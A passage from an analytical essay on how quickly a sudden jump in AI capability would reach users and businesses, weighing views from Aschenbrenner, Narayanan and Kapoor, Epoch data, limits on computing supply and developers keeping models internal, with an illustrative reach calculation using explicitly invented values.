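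Aschenbrenner named Devin as an early glimpse of the remote worker, though he said he did not know how well it worked. By June 2026 Devin could work through the night on Fable 5, but the revenue of its maker, Cognition, grew no faster than before. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction of a sudden jump, because he was writing about agents that work alone for weeks, which he expected by the end of 2027. But so far the closest thing to a remote worker has reached large employers inside a product that Cognition had been selling since 2024.

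Aschenbrenner also credited builders with some of the unhobbling, attributing Devin's lead over plain GPT-4 on SWE-bench to its scaffold. If product companies do part of the work of turning a model into an employee, a jump in the model alone will not bypass all of them. He also conceded that regulation or public choice could easily slow AI's spread in law and medicine.

### Prepared companies as the fast route

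Builders of early products assume that someone will always have to find customers, connect the model to their data and get the necessary approvals. OpenAI has so far left most industries to outside developers. If that remains true after a jump, the new model will reach users through companies such as Harvey and Cursor, which have already done this work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found some support for this in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. On OpenRouter, almost all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. According to Epoch, the switch was fast largely because customers can plug a new model into software they already run. By comparison, one new version of the iPhone's operating system took about five weeks to reach half of eligible phones and about five months to reach 70 percent.

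The OpenRouter figure counts tokens, and a few heavy users can move most of the tokens to a new model while many light users don't switch. This may be why Aubakirova and colleagues found many OpenRouter users still on an older Claude model after its successor came out. The releases Epoch looked at also came before Fable 5, which is much more expensive.

Putting a better model into a popular product does not guarantee that people will choose it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were a large step forward in 2024. About a year after the first ones appeared, fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 percent of paying ones used them on a given day, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. These users already had the product and could pick another model from the menu without anyone's approval.

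A much stronger model could also weaken the prepared companies' position by writing the code that connects it to a customer's systems. Claude Code has already written most of another Anthropic product, Cowork. In the hypothetical example of the adoption lag, the prepared company's customers waited 9 weeks. Customers of a company starting from nothing waited 44 weeks, including 24 for the product to be built. If the new model cut the building time to two weeks, they would wait 22 weeks. The prepared company's lead would shrink from 35 weeks to 13, and 12 of those 13 weeks would be the time customers take to approve a new supplier.

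Approval is harder for a model to speed up, because in an afternoon it can write software that reads a hospital's records, but it cannot give itself access to them. In their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people allow it to do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of work. A sudden jump in capability leaves the system's power unchanged.

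### Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. They divide technological change into invention (better AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In an example from a reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell, training a new language model is invention, using it to improve a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is adoption.

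Casetext had prepared its product, CoCounsel, early enough to sell it before OpenAI announced the model inside it, so the public saw no delay from innovation. But nearly a year later, most lawyers at the large firms that had introduced CoCounsel still had no hands-on training, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this lack of training to matter more than the early launch.

*AGI is not a milestone* applies the same reasoning to a sudden jump. It argues that no level of ability would have immediate effects across the economy, because companies would still need products, trained staff, new ways of working and rules about who is liable. It is "extremely skeptical" of agents as drop-in replacements for workers. Its clearest example is medical research, where an AI system, however able, could not do a researcher's whole job unless society let it run large experiments on people. The paper says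 society should not and will not allow this.

Narayanan later tested this against programming, in a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its AI research Claude now does. He observed that many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet release software only moderately faster. His explanation is that once people understand a job well enough to write it down as a task, they can hand it to AI, but a person still has to do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He therefore does not expect a sudden change even if AI can do every separate task in most office jobs. The study of GitHub developers whose gains shrank nearer the finished product is consistent with his explanation, as is Hua's finding that Fable 5 barely changed how much work developers merged.

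Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption takes "decades" is harder to defend. Epoch fitted a trend to the spread of household technologies such as telephones and microwaves, which predicted that ChatGPT would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. It reached 10 percent in just under two years and 30 percent in about two and a half. But using a chatbot once a week is shallow adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about companies reorganising their work around a technology. The best evidence against them on that measure is the study of companies using Cursor, whose developers needed only weeks to start handing over more complex work. Those were software teams with an employer's permission and an easy way to check results, and a hospital would be a much harder test.

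Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani restated the position in November 2026, when they announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* charts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second, since they predict a century of progress in a few years. People who want to preserve existing professions and procedures do the reverse. STABL's founders want to take both seriously and think too few others do.

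Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Some people say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster and still safe, for instance by doing part of the testing in computer simulations. This is a change of emphasis from the essays of 2025. If institutions can reform, the 12 weeks a customer takes to approve a product are partly a matter of choice, and a government or a profession could shorten the wait before a jump arrives.

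In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. He still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But a self-improving AI is one of the most likely sources of a large, sudden jump, so the framework is least certain in the case where people most want to apply it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes the opposing belief that superintelligence, unlike electricity or the internet, would transform the world very soon after it arrived. People who hold this belief expect such a system to remove the obstacles itself, which no earlier technology could do.

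### Abilities that nobody planned for

Most jumps so far have been easy to predict. Programmers knew in 2022 that models would get better at writing code, and lawyers knew what they would use a model for once it stopped inventing cases. A company can design a product around an ability like that while it is still weak.

A company can prepare only in general ways for an ability that nobody foresaw. Connections to a customer's files, a secure computer for the agent to work on and permissions should be useful whatever the next model can do, while a screen or a fixed sequence of steps is useful only for the job its designers had in mind. Suppose a new model could run a whole negotiation between two companies. A legal product would have the contracts, the client's past deals and the law firm's approval, but no way to talk to the other side and no authority to agree to anything. Its makers would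 have to add both, and the firm's partners would have to decide whether they wanted them.

Users sometimes find an unforeseen use before the company does, if the product is open-ended enough. People were using Claude Code on tomato plants and damaged photo files before Anthropic built Cowork for them. StackBlitz designed WebContainers for professional programmers and discovered years later that they suited people who could not program. These cases are a reason to expect some unplanned uses to reach people quickly, though nobody can predict which ones.

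Companies with early access to a model can learn of an unforeseen ability before release. Casetext had GPT-4 months before the public did, but under a secrecy agreement that only a few of its customers could join. Such a preview gives a company time to rebuild its product, but its other customers cannot start reviewing a model they have not heard of. For them, the approval and learning stages would therefore begin on release day even if the company were ready.

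Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, fears that the public could encounter a far more capable system after little experience with the versions in between. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, she told Narayanan that AI developers might use their models mainly to speed up their own research and release only enough products to keep investors happy. Narayanan replied that the effect on everyone else would be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies. He argued that models learn to handle unusual cases mostly by working in real organisations, so a developer could not complete that learning in private.

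Cotra proposed two observations that might change Narayanan's mind, and he agreed that both would. The first was a general personal assistant that worked well from the start at sending emails and booking flights. The second was evidence from inside AI companies that staff had begun to let AI lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums of money. Narayanan called the second "really strong evidence". Anthropic's figures on its own research do not show this. Narayanan reads them as showing that people delegate tasks to Claude, which falls short of running a company on it.

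### Computing supply

A developer has a limited number of chips on release day. Suppose they are 80 percent busy and the new model needs twice as much computing for each answer. Once a quarter of existing use has moved to the new model, the chips are full, because 80 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 2) = 100. That leaves no room for new customers or for existing users who ask more. An agent that works through the night uses far more computing than one that answers a question, so a jump in how long agents can work would fill the chips even sooner.

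Developers could keep more chips in reserve, but the expense would be dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he spends more cautiously on computing than some rivals because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company (Fortune, 2026). An unexpected jump would make such a miscalculation more likely, since nobody would have ordered chips for it. Until more chips arrive, the developer has to ration the model by price or usage limits, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The customers who can pay most get it first, regardless of how many people have finished products waiting for it.

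### Models that stay inside the developer

All three positions assume that the developer sells the model. On 24 November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported that this was in doubt at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind many of the products in this history. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), both have models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

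Two weeks earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had written that they expected highly capable models to remain widely available. If the two companies do hold back such models, a company that prepared for them will gain little from its work, because it won't be able to buy the model its product needs. That would repeat, for longer, the two months when only Project Glasswing's partners could use a Mythos-class model.

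Mills describes a middle course, in which a developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. The developer might choose established products, which would make Harvey or Cognition more valuable than ever, or it might build its own, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and leave the others with older models. Building its own earns the developer more per customer and lets it see how people use the model, so a company that prepared for the model should not count on being chosen.

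Holding a model back also makes a later jump bigger. If a developer skips two releases and sells the third model, customers get three generations of progress on one day. They may have had some warning, since outsiders can sometimes see what an unreleased model can do. When an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude, companies building tools for mathematicians learned what to expect, but not when they could buy it.

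### An estimate of immediate reach

A rough calculation shows where these positions part. Immediate reach here means the share of all the possible new use of a model that people could start on the day it comes out. It is the product of three shares:

reach = (possible users already on a prepared product) × (those who can afford the model) × (new uses the product supports)

With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 6 percent. Out of 100 possible users, 30 already have a suitable product, and 15 of those can pay for the new model. Each of the 15 can use it for 40 percent of the new jobs it could do. So 15 percent of possible users have at least some access, while 6 percent of the possible use is available.

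The other rows below use values that each position or situation would suggest. They are invented too, and only the differences between them matter.

| Case | On a prepared product | Can afford the model | New uses supported | Immediate reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Aschenbrenner's remote worker | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Prepared companies in a well-served field | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 28% |
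| An ability that nobody foresaw | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| A model kept internal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

Aschenbrenner disputes the first and third factors. He argues that if an agent can join a company as an employee does, it needs no special product and can do whatever an employee with a computer can do. Both factors would then be 1, except in fields such as law and medicine, and only money and computing supply would limit the model's use. Supporters of prepared companies accept all three factors but think the first and third are already high in fields such as coding, where many companies have competed for years. The table assumes they are right and uses 0.8 and 0.7.

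Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every number in the first row and still call the result misleading, because it measures what people could do with the model, not what they do with it. Their objection amounts to adding a fourth factor, the share of supported uses that people hand over to the model in the first weeks. If that share were a tenth, the 6 percent would fall to 0.6 percent. Aschenbrenner's 50 percent would fall to 5 percent, unless an AI remote worker could also persuade its colleagues to trust it. Whether it could is the main point on which he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

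The price factor is probably the easiest to set too high, though it looks less controversial. Epoch estimated that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025, and the share had been falling slowly as free users joined faster. Replacing 0.5 with 0.05 in the first row gives a reach of 0.6 percent for the general public. Businesses can pay more, but some of Ramp's customers have made a cheaper model the default for their staff, so some employees would not get the stronger model on the first day even if their employers could afford it.

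The formula also treats the factors as independent, but they are related. People on a prepared product tend to work for companies with money, so the share of them who can afford the new model is probably higher than among office workers in general. However, the more people prepared products bring to the model on release day, the sooner computing capacity runs out and the higher the developer has to set the price, so a field in which everyone was prepared would not get the full benefit.
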